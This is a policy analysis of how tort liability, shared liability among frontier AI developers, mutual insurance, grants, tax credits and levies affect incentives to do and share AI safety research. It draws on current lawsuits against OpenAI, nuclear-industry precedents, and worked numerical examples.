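The figures are invented, but they illustrate that the effect of liability depends on whether victims can prove their case without the developer's help and whether courts reliably excuse a developer that tested and acted on the results. Liability encourages testing if either condition holds and discourages it otherwise.

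Even under strict liability, evidence of fault can hurt a developer, because a plaintiff who already has a winning case can use it to seek punitive damages. Legislators could abolish punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering, but Ramakrishnan considers that a serious drawback, since ordinary compensation alone can deter too little. Abolishing them would also rule out Weil's proposal for near misses. Strict liability may also lead a developer to release a model openly, because victims will then find it harder to trace an attack to that model. Under negligence, a jury might hold such a release against the developer.

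Courts can make ignorance less useful to developers by requiring less proof of causation. In negligence, a plaintiff normally has to show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. If the careless part was skipping a test, she has to show that the test would have changed what happened. Ramakrishnan points out that judges often relax this requirement. In a 1998 case, *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court held that when conduct is negligent because it makes a type of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Under this reasoning, a developer that skipped an obvious test could lose even though nobody knows what the test would have found. But the plaintiff would still need evidence that the model contributed to the harm.

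### Safety testing in the suits against OpenAI

Lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT offer an early look at how lawyers use safety testing. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, both sides rely on OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o. The family's complaint alleges that chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). OpenAI answered that the model had passed its tests and pointed to its published safety scorecard.

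OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron (2025), in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports that the company attributed it at least partly to misuse of the product and noted that its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. No court has yet settled either question. Never testing GPT-4o for effects on mental health would have weakened OpenAI's answer to the charge of carelessness, but a test that the model failed would probably have been the family's best evidence. A developer that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to favor tests it thinks its model will pass, and counting its tests would not reveal this bias.

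The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, has also sued over GPT-4o. Ramakrishnan reports that the estate accuses Microsoft of approving the model's release through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, knowing that the companies had cut testing short. If that is true, evidence of what Microsoft knew may exist only because the companies set up a joint review.

Liability can also discourage companies from publishing the rules their models are meant to follow. The parents of Bowen Wan, an epilepsy patient, allege that ChatGPT designed her schedule for stopping her medication before she died. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior. The rulebook doesn't let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted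 text, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection their daughter needed. These allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not answered them in court when the report appeared. A spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model that has since been discontinued. Regardless of the suit's merits, a competitor might respond to it by keeping its own rulebook private or making it vaguer.

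The litigation has grown quickly but has not settled who was at fault. By 1 December 2026 OpenAI faced 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss a separate suit by the estate of Adams's son, but he decided only whether it could proceed alongside the state case over her death, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five similar cases, including one in which a judge had refused to dismiss the claims.

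Companies can also be sued over their safety claims. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI, alleging that it advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). If such suits succeed, companies may become more careful about publishing favourable test results as well as bad ones. That would be an improvement where the results are misleading, but it could also keep companies from publishing accurate results that are easy to attack.

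### Do good records protect a developer?

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that transparency reduces the liability exposure of responsible developers. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can significantly reduce an operator's exposure and make insurance and finance easier to obtain. It also credits the strict documentation rules for aviation software with reducing uncertainty about liability.

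These examples come from industries in which regulators demand extensive records. An aircraft software company has to keep documentation, so it can only choose how good its records are. An AI developer may also be able to skip a test entirely, which is what worries Ramakrishnan and Wagner. The nuclear evidence suggests that good records help a company once everyone has to keep them. It is less informative about whether a company would volunteer to create records that might turn out to be unfavorable.

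Kierans and colleagues argue more persuasively that a common practice can still fall short of reasonable care. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice. A court could similarly decide that a cheap test was so obviously worthwhile that every developer who skipped it was negligent. Developers could not then protect themselves by all staying ignorant of what the test would show, at least when the harm was plainly traceable to one of their models.

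The malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan favours could also help. In its stronger form, if a plaintiff showed that a model had behaved egregiously, the developer would have the burden of proving to the jury that it had taken reasonable care. That would be hard without test records, so records would become more valuable to a careful developer, though a record of an unsolved problem could still cause its defence to fail.

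Companies also weigh considerations other than legal risk. OpenAI, for example, publishes test results despite the risk of lawsuits. Ramakrishnan agrees that it would be a mistake to treat frontier developers as entirely self-interested, but he thinks it would be equally unwise to assume that they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products. The incentive he describes probably matters most in marginal decisions, such as whether to fund an expensive follow-up study of an unwelcome result.

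### Making silence more expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider several changes to counteract the problem. One would impose extra damages on a developer that loses a suit and either had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident or had not taken reasonable measures to do so. These damages could go to the plaintiff or the government.

This would give a developer a reason to monitor its systems and report accidents before someone else found them. But the penalty applies only if the plaintiff wins, and she may lose because of the developer's ignorance. In the strict liability example above, victims can prove their case against an untested developer only 20% of the time. Courts would have to quadruple the damages, to $40 billion, for testing to break even, and few developers could pay that.

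The proposal also gives developers only a limited reward for sharing. A developer that reports an incident avoids the extra damages, but it still owes ordinary damages and earns nothing for the accidents its report prevents at other companies. It could also satisfy the rule by telling only the government, and then its rivals might never hear about the incident. The rule mostly punishes developers who are later found to have kept quiet, and it covers incident records much better than safety methods.

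Wagner (2022) has since argued, in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, that companies should have to rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know about widespread harms, as well as disclose what they do know. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", in which a court makes the defendant pay for research into the harm. If the results are public, other companies and their customers can use them, which an award of money would not achieve. But the research would still come only after a lawsuit and would cover only the harm at issue in that suit.

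Ramakrishnan would also consider extra damages for a developer that causes harm without having hired competent, credibly independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically. This avoids some of the difficulty of judging what the company should have found, because it is fairly easy to establish whether it hired anyone. It could also spread some knowledge between companies, since an evaluator that works for several developers will learn which tests are useful. But the proposal does not require anyone to publish the evaluator's findings, and an evaluator bound by a strict confidentiality agreement may be unable to warn another client about the same danger. "Credibly independent" would also be hard to define, given his doubts about evaluators' ties to the companies they assess.

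After a catastrophe, he would also make officers and directors personally liable if they had not brought in outside investigators. They could pay only a tiny part of the damage, but they would care about losing their own fortunes even when the company was already certain to fail. Personal liability is therefore more useful than extra corporate damages for the largest accidents. But it would encourage officers and directors to commission investigations rather than to share the results.

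Under his most interesting suggestion for shared knowledge, a developer that caused a catastrophe would owe penalties or extra damages if it had omitted a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that might plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. Its officers and directors could also be personally liable. Every developer would then have a reason to find out what its competitors do and copy what works. In ordinary negligence cases, a plaintiff can already point to a better practice used by the defendant's competitor, but this rule would attach a fixed consequence to that comparison.

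In the five-developer example, such a rule could also help fund research. Suppose the developers can pay all their damages, one of them has patented the method, and courts double the damages for any accident the method would have prevented. The most each rival would pay for a licence then rises from $40 million to $80 million. But if each developer has only $10 billion, doubling the damages has no effect on the company, because it loses everything either way. Personal liability for its leaders might still have some effect.

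Nobody can breach the rule until one developer has adopted the precaution, so if none of the five pays for the research, none faces the penalty. The rule would therefore do more to spread existing methods than to bring about new ones, unless the inventor could charge for its work. If the inventor keeps the method secret, its rivals could face penalties for omitting a precaution they had no practical way to learn about, unless legislators made an exception. Developers might also argue at length about whether they are comparable, or whether a precaution suited to one model would have worked on another.

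### When a company faces ruin

Larger damages can also make a developer more reckless. A developer may know that it has caused an enormous accident long before a court orders it to pay. Ramakrishnan warns that if the developer expects the judgment to bankrupt it, it may "gamble for resurrection" by taking further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion and expects to owe $15 billion in damages for an accident. If it waits for the judgment, its owners will be left with nothing. If it rushes out a more powerful model that has a 10% chance of earning $20 billion, they have a 10% chance of keeping $15 billion after the damages are paid. They have no financial reason to worry about the new model causing a second accident, because the damages from the first already exceed everything the company has. The prospect of a government rescue might not stop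 the people in charge from taking this gamble, since they could still lose their jobs, wealth and reputations if the company failed.

A negligence rule may weaken this temptation a little, because the developer has some chance of winning the first case and behaving recklessly in the meantime might turn the jury against it. But any rule that can bankrupt a company creates some of the same incentive, and extra damages for silence would put more companies at risk of bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan finds this incentive especially worrying in an industry where companies are already racing to build more capable systems.

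In a 2024 newspaper article, he recommended relying on tort law because detailed regulation might be premature. He now thinks that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging and that, even with his proposed changes, liability is unlikely to overcome the incentives it creates. He would therefore require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks in advance, and give independent parties the legal power to check that they do.

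Regulation can fail in a similar way. Ramakrishnan lists the Toxic Substances Control Act among the laws that push manufacturers to test, but according to figures Wagner collected, the Environmental Protection Agency had required testing for only 4% of new chemicals through 1983, and about 17% of the notices that companies filed under the Act contained any information on long-term safety. Wagner (2004) later argued that existing laws fail to make companies assess the harm they may do, and penalize those that assess it anyway by regulating them further. A developer that expects a bad test result to bring new restrictions has the same reason to avoid the test as one that expects a lawsuit. A duty to test would have to specify what to test for and apply to every developer, including those that have so far found nothing wrong.

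## Making developers answer for one another: shared liability and mutual insurance

Under ordinary liability, a developer that gives its rivals a safety method gains nothing from the accidents the rivals avoid. One way to change this is to make developers pay for part of the harm that others cause. They would then have a financial reason to care how safe their rivals' systems are, and might pay for research that the whole industry could use.

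### Paying for a rival's disaster

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. At present the victims bear that loss. For a sense of scale, the paper cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

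Friedman, a law student when he wrote the proposal, modelled it on the guaranty funds that US states set up for insurance. When an insurance company fails, the state's fund pays its customers' outstanding claims, within limits, and collects the money from the surviving insurers.

Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating this from the computing power it uses, the number of parameters in its models (the values that training adjusts) and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, uses a similar formula to set each bank's payments. The aim is to let a developer reduce its bill for other companies' disasters by becoming less risky. But the three measures mostly track size, so a developer that made its model much safer without making it smaller or less popular would owe the same as before.

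Friedman expects developers to respond by making agreements with one another. They might agree to develop and share tools that detect and constrain dangerous behaviour, because a tool that prevents a rival's catastrophe would now save them money too. They might also agree on safety practices and outside audits. He thinks such cooperation would probably be legal under antitrust law, but suggests writing an exemption into the statute.

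The rule would apply only after a court found a developer liable. Friedman acknowledges that if courts rarely do so, developers will have little reason to fear paying for one another. Shared liability therefore does not help a victim who cannot prove what caused the harm. It could make proof harder to get, since a whole industry would lose money if the plaintiff won.

### The five developers under shared liability

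Suppose that in the five-developer example, the other four developers each pay $7.5 billion of the $30 billion in damage that the responsible developer cannot cover.

A developer that funds the project and keeps the method secret saves $10 million, as before. If it shares the method, it also saves $7.5 million for each of the four rivals that use it, for a total of $40 million. Sharing is now worth $30 million to the developer, compared with nothing under individual liability.

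| | Individual liability, developers can pay in full | Individual liability, each can pay $10bn | Shared liability, each can pay $10bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor's saving if it keeps the method secret | $40m | $10m | $10m |
| Inventor's saving if all five use the method | $40m | $10m | $40m |
| Industry's saving if all five use the method | $200m | $50m | $200m |
| Inventor's saving plus the most it could charge four rivals for licences | $200m | $50m | $80m |

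The industry saves $200 million in total, so a joint project is again worth funding, as it was when every developer could pay its damages in full. But each developer would still prefer to let the others fund it, and none would spend $100 million alone to save $40 million.

A patent doesn't solve this problem, although it could if every developer were able to pay its own damages in full. Under shared liability, a rival that adopts the method saves only $10 million itself, so it will not pay more than that for a licence. The other $30 million goes to the four companies that would have had to cover its unpaid damages. An inventor could therefore earn at most $40 million in fees on top of its own $40 million saving, which is $20 million short of the cost. The developers would need a collective agreement in which each one paid for the benefit it gets when all of them use the method.

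They might also have to pay one another to use it. If the method saved a developer $10 million but slowed its model down and cost it $15 million in sales, the developer would not adopt the method voluntarily. The other four would save $30 million between them if it did, so they could afford to cover the $5 million difference.

Splitting the loss equally also gives the strongest incentive to share. Suppose instead that each system starts with a 0.5% chance of an accident and a perfect regulator sets each developer's share in proportion to its actual risk. An inventor that kept the method secret would be safer than its rivals, so it would owe less whenever one of them caused a disaster. The inventor would save about $34 million by keeping the method secret and $40 million by sharing it.

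The inventor would still be better off sharing, but only by about $6 million, which a modest commercial advantage from secrecy could outweigh. A formula that rewards each developer for being safer than its rivals also gives it a reason not to share safety knowledge with them.

The example works partly because the other four can afford their shares. After paying $7.5 billion, each would have $2.5 billion left, so the whole industry would be close to insolvency if a second disaster struck. The five together could pay at most $50 billion, so even under shared liability, the victims of a pandemic would bear most of the damage.

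### Would developers become careless?

The obvious objection to making developers pay for one another's disasters is moral hazard. People sometimes take more risks when somebody else will pay for part of the damage.

Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the other developers pay only after the responsible one has spent everything it has. In the example, a developer that causes an accident loses its $10 billion under either rule, so it has just as much reason to be careful. He also points out that individual liability already has this problem, because a company that cannot pay for a disaster leaves the public to bear the cost. Shared liability would move that cost to other developers, giving them more reason to restrain a rival the more reckless they think it has become.

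This last reply depends on whether developers can restrain one another. The threshold keeps a developer's own incentive from weakening but does not strengthen it. Any additional pressure has to come from rivals, who cannot inspect the developer's models or delay a release without its consent. A developer that thinks it is winning the race for the market may refuse.

Friedman isn't sure that an exhaustion threshold would suit AI, because bankrupting a developer could interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous company acquire its staff and technology. He considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum, a percentage of what the developer can pay, or a decision by a public authority. To limit moral hazard under these alternatives, he suggests treating the other developers' payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay, and restricting its access to government grants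 and regulatory safe harbours.

A lower trigger in the example would give developers more reason to share the method but less reason to adopt it. If the others started paying once damages passed $5 billion, and nobody had to repay them, a developer would save only $5 million by using the method on its own system, but $8.75 million for each rival that used it.

### What happened in nuclear power

The American nuclear industry has had a form of shared liability since 1975, and Trout presents its history as a precedent for AI. Utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act required operators to carry liability insurance, concentrated legal responsibility on them, and promised government money for larger losses. Insurers pooled their resources to provide the cover through what became American Nuclear Insurers.

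ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

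In 1975 Congress added a second layer of coverage. If an accident caused more damage than the operator's own insurance could pay for, every operator in the country would have to contribute. They would pay only after the accident, much as developers would under Friedman's proposal.

Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Operators realized that one company's accident could turn the public and regulators against all of them, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards. INPO inspects plants, does research, collects good practices and grades operators. It relies mainly on peer pressure, but an operator must belong to INPO to buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer the industry set up after the accident. INPO's inspections also affect NEIL's premiums.

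Trout argues that the 1975 rule was not enough to make operators cooperate. In his account, they created neither a mutual insurer nor an effective body to regulate themselves until they had experienced a disaster and started paying premiums in advance. He is wrong about the mutual, because utilities founded Nuclear Mutual Limited in 1973. But it was not a response to shared liability, since it predated the 1975 rule and insured damage to the utilities' own plants rather than harm to outsiders.

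The earlier mutual also complicates Trout's case for mutual insurance. The industry had owned an insurer for six years before Three Mile Island without creating anything like INPO. The accident, and the fear of tighter regulation that followed, probably did more to change operators' behaviour than the form of their insurance did.

The 1975 layer was a fairly weak test of shared liability. It initially exposed an operator to at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, far less than the billions that Friedman's rule could cost a developer. Claims from Three Mile Island stayed within the first layer of insurance, so the other operators never had to contribute. They cooperated to protect their reputation and licences.

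Shared interests also gave operators a reason to withhold some information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. They abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. INPO's safety ratings are also usually private. The public did not necessarily learn more as the industry became better at sharing knowledge among its members.

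Two other conditions helped INPO succeed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could revoke an operator's licence, and INPO once used this power indirectly by giving the Commission damaging information, which led to the removal of a company's top executives. Most utilities were also local monopolies when INPO began, so they lost few customers by helping one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and staff.

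### A single insurer for the industry

Trout concludes that developers need to start paying before a disaster happens. He would require the few frontier developers to carry insurance against specific catastrophes, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more each. Insurers could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers could not satisfy the rule by insuring themselves through a subsidiary, as Google and Microsoft otherwise might.

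Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the growth of AI insurance, although he says it did not fund his research. It is less clear that the company would benefit from the outcome he prefers, a non-profit mutual that the frontier developers would own.

He expects ordinary insurers to refuse such large policies. After talking with insurers, he thought a few might cover up to several hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, but that coverage would become unavailable somewhere above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and would threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint pool if they did not. The pool would charge more than the mutual and probably invest less in prevention.

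A single mutual could fund research that no member would fund alone. When insurers compete, one that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a cheaper insurer, which then gets the benefit. A mutual that covers every frontier developer keeps most of the benefit within its membership, and a legal requirement to insure stops members from leaving to avoid the cost. Trout describes this as forcing developers to buy into a joint venture on safety research. The companies could also lend engineers to the mutual and vote for its board, which would give them some influence over one another's behaviour.

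Insurers have paid for safety knowledge before. Car insurers developed crashworthiness tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and lobbied to make airbags compulsory. Trout also cites evidence that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses than competing ones do.

However, a mutual's incentive to fund the project depends heavily on how much cover it provides. If it insured each of the five developers for $2 billion, the method would reduce its expected claims by only $10 million, which would not by itself justify spending $100 million on the project. It would break even only if it covered each developer for $20 billion, roughly the most that Trout thinks any company can obtain commercially. Since the members own the mutual, they could also tell it to count what they would save on uninsured damages. Under individual liability, that would raise the total savings to $60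 million, which is still too little. Under shared liability, the total would be $200 million, and the mutual could fund the project by charging each member $20 million.

The two proposals complement each other because shared liability makes the research valuable to developers as a group, and compulsory membership of a mutual could prevent them from leaving one another to pay for it. Friedman hopes developers would form a mutual voluntarily, as many of the largest US law firms have. Trout thinks shared liability would make the collective problem more obvious but might not be enough to solve it.

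Friedman and Trout disagree more about what is wrong with the market. Friedman sees three main problems: developers' inability to pay damages, the race between them, and the slowness of regulation. Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main problem, partly because the largest companies could already pay $20 billion. He also objects that the standard theory counts only a company's current financial assets and leaves out future profits, what the company would lose by going bankrupt, and goals other than money. He puts more weight on the race for the market, research spillovers, the industry's shared reputation and overconfident founders.

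Trout's figures date from mid-2025, and some of the start-ups he worried about have since become much richer. But his conclusion depends on the size of the disaster. If the damage is $20 billion, a shared layer may rarely be needed. For a disaster the size of Katrina, it could matter a lot, because the damage might exceed one developer's wealth but not the industry's. For a disaster costing trillions, neither proposal would come close to full payment. Trout had earlier proposed that the government insure such risks and charge developers for it.

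Negligence law could also discourage a mutual from research that raises the industry standard, because a higher standard may expose its members to more lawsuits. Trout warns that a monopoly insurer might then help the worst companies catch up but do little to improve on the best. Insurers can also reduce claims by helping customers avoid blame, and he cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information. He therefore thinks insurance works best with clear, strict liability.

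Even a well-designed mutual would fund only some kinds of research. Trout thinks insurers might support tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for controlling untrustworthy systems, and possibly research on how models work internally. He does not expect them to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' existing products. If today's approach to building AI turns out to be fundamentally unsafe, the search for an alternative would need other funding.

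A mutual would also have little reason to give its results to outsiders. Trout's requirement covers only a few frontier developers, so a smaller company or a foreign competitor might never receive a method the members had paid for. Members would still have some reason to share it if they feared an outsider's accident would damage the industry's reputation.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers are still far from offering the cover that Trout wants. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, describes a Munich Re policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that the biggest developers could afford billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it.

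Anthropic gave investors a similar warning when it prepared to go public. In its filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company says that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance can also fall short in more ordinary cases. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

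General policies that do not mention AI cover more than 90% of insured AI risks, according to an estimate by the broker Aon reported in Hindustan Times. These policies leave room for disputes over whether the insurer has to pay, and some insurers are preparing to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, as National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains.

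By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, and few had appeared in customers' policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step and that it will advise clients to look for other insurers if theirs exclude it.

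Specialist AI policies can also have large gaps. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. That exclusion could rule out most frontier models, because even their developers do not fully understand how they work.

These policies may still produce some safety knowledge. Insurers often set premiums by running simulations to see how often a system makes mistakes, which amounts to an outside audit. But competing insurers have a commercial reason to keep the results to themselves, and a $50 million policy gives them little reason to study disasters that would cost billions.

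Insurance can also discourage people from reporting problems. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could help enforce a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls. If staff reported a safety issue internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny executives cover for their personal liability. Executives might respond by fixing the problem, but they might also discourage staff from making such reports.

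## Paying for safety research: grants, prizes, tax credits and levies

Liability and insurance reward safety research only insofar as it reduces the damages somebody has to pay. A government or a foundation can instead pay for the research directly and ask the researchers to publish it. A funder that cares about public safety can count the accidents prevented at every company when it decides how much to pay. It can also pay for work on harms that courts are unlikely to address. Weil gives the example of election interference, which he doesn't expect to lead to many successful lawsuits.

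### What each payment buys

A grant pays for agreed work whether or not it succeeds, so the funder bears the risk of failure, whereas a prize leaves that risk with the researcher. If a project cost $100 million and had an 80% chance of success, a company that expected no other benefit would need a prize of at least $125 million to attempt it. A judge must also be able to tell whether someone has won the prize, which is difficult when even developers cannot verify that a model is aligned.

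Some prizes offer only prestige. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organizations a year, which would have to publish certain safety practices or tools to receive it. The medal is modeled on the Baldrige award for quality in American business, which carries no cash. An analysis commissioned by the US standards agency estimated the award's benefits at about 820 times its costs. The benefits came mainly from companies improving their own processes, so the estimate is weak evidence that a medal would lead a company to help its competitors.

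A developer can also pledge part of its own resources to safety research. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. According to Arbel, the team got only 1% to 2%, and OpenAI disbanded it within a year. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a developer keeps such a pledge, and a pledge to spend a share of profits would produce nothing while the company was losing money.

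A levy requires every developer above some threshold to pay, and a public body spends the money on research without having to wait for an accident or identify a wrongdoer. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list the usual difficulties with taxes on AI's harms: measuring what to tax, working out who bears the cost, stopping companies from moving to avoid the tax, and avoiding damage to innovation. A levy produces research only if the law reserves the money for it. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would tax AI companies' equity, but the resulting fund would have to make distributions to the public.

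| Instrument | Who pays | What the money buys | When payment falls due | Is publication a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Government or foundation | Agreed work, whatever it finds | Before or during the work | If the funder requires it |
| Prize | Government or foundation | A result that meets a stated test | After success | If the rules require it |
| Tax credit | Taxpayers | Part of a developer's own research spending | When the developer settles its taxes | Yes, in the main US proposal |
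| Research-share pledge | The developer | Staff, computing power or money for research | When the developer chooses | Only if the pledge includes it |
| Levy | Every developer covered | Research chosen by a public body | On a schedule set by law | If the law requires it |

### Tax credits for safety work

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for spending on safety and security research. A developer would qualify only if it spent more than in the previous year, published its findings, and maintained a public policy for managing dangerous capabilities. It could redact findings for security reasons. The credit would expire after ten years. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the advocacy group was asking Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package.

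The subsidy may be worth much less than 25% of a company's research spending. In the group's explainer, *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a company that spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives $10 million, which he describes as income exempt from tax. A true credit would cut the company's tax bill by $10 million. Exempting $10 million of income from the 21% federal corporate tax would save it only $2.1 million, or about 5% of its research spending.

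The rule about the previous year is meant to make the credit pay for new research. But Haykel applies the 25% to all $40 million. If the company had spent $39 million the year before, an extra $1 million of research would earn it the full $10 million credit. A credit on the increase alone would cost the Treasury $250,000. Either version discourages a single large project, because unusually high spending one year makes it harder to qualify the next.

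In *Racing to Safety*, Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal-Cohen propose a broader plan (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel 2026). They claim that developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capabilities as on safety, and they suggest a tax credit for safety research modelled on the 1983 Orphan Drug Act, which subsidized treatments for rare diseases. Arbel points out that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed which drugs they chose to develop. He thinks a safety credit could similarly influence where a research director assigns the next team of engineers.

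Regulators approved hundreds of orphan drugs in the decades after the Orphan Drug Act. But the Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales for each approved use, so the approvals can't all be attributed to the tax credit. Exclusivity would also be a poor way to spread a safety method. Arbel accepts that research credits leave part of the spillover problem unsolved. He suggests that inventors patent safety techniques and license them to everyone at modest rates, or that governments favour safety leaders when they buy AI services.

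The plan would also give a tax credit to customers who buy AI services that meet a safety standard. Arbel gives the example of a 10% credit on the price of each token, the unit of text that developers charge for. The credit would encourage developers to adopt safety methods, which research funding alone does not do. It would also reach foreign developers that sell in the United States.

According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft, companies would pay surcharges for preventable risks and return past tax benefits after a significant safety failure. The money would go to independent research and safety benchmarks. Like damages, these penalties would discourage reporting, because a developer that might have to repay several years of credits has another reason not to disclose an accident, unless disclosing it reduces the repayment.

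### The five developers with a subsidy

In the five-developer example, the size of the grant needed to persuade one developer to carry out the $100 million project alone depends on how much that developer would save in damages.

| Liability rule | Developer's own saving | Grant needed | Total benefit if all five use the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100m | $200m |
| Individual, developers can pay only $10bn | $10m | $90m | $200m |
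| Individual, developers can pay in full | $40m | $60m | $200m |
| Shared, developers can pay only $10bn each | $40m if it shares the method | $60m | $200m |

Even the $100 million grant is worth paying, provided the developer publishes the method and other developers use it. Liability lowers the public cost by making the developer cover part of it. Grants and liability therefore work better together than either does alone, at least when liability does not deter the developer from doing the research.

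The funder may find it hard to pay only $60 million. Suppose it invites all five developers to bid for the work and requires the winner to publish. Each developer will save the same amount in damages whether it or a rival wins, so none has a reason to bid less than the full $100 million. The $60 million grant works only if the funder approaches a single developer that believes nobody else will do the project if it refuses.

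A 25% credit would be worth $25 million, which is too little to make one developer act alone in any of these cases. It would also be too little to make a joint project worthwhile under individual liability if the developers could pay only $10 billion each. Together they would spend $75 million after the credit to save $50 million in damages, so they would need a 50% credit to break even.

A $20 million levy on each developer would cover the whole cost without requiring their agreement. If developers could pay damages in full, each would gain a net $20 million. If they could pay only $10 billion, each would lose a net $10 million, and without liability each would lose the full $20 million. Developers will therefore probably resist a levy most when they would pay the least in damages, which is also when the public most needs the levy.

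### A state insurer that charges for risk

In 2024 Trout proposed charging developers for the risks they create and spending some of the money on research they could share. The scheme builds on *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which recommends clear liability and compulsory insurance. For disasters too large to insure, the government would take over the developer's liability in exchange for a fee.

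The scheme would cover every developer that trained a model above a certain level of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. The developer would pay before each training run. Trout wanted to improve on the fees that the government had charged nuclear operators for similar protection. Those fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so operators could not lower them by running the plant more carefully.

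In the five-developer example, a developer would pay a fee of $200 million for a system with a 0.5% chance of causing a $40 billion accident. A method that reduced the chance to 0.4% would save the developer $40 million, even if the developer could never pay $40 billion in damages. Because the developer pays in advance, the fee could also cover the risk of a catastrophe after which no lawsuit would be possible.

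Trout proposes that officials estimate the damage from each type of disaster, then survey experts about how likely it is. The experts would include the developers, who know more about their systems than officials do. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, Drazen Prelec's scoring method, which pays people for giving answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

Suppose the survey asks whether models of a certain size have more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Each expert answers and also predicts how the others will answer. If 40% say yes but the average prediction was 25%, "yes" is more common than predicted and scores the logarithm of 40/25, or about 0.47, while "no" scores the logarithm of 60/75, or about −0.22. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so an expert who believes the risk is high will expect that view to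 be more common than the average respondent predicts. She therefore expects to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as she believes most of the others will too.

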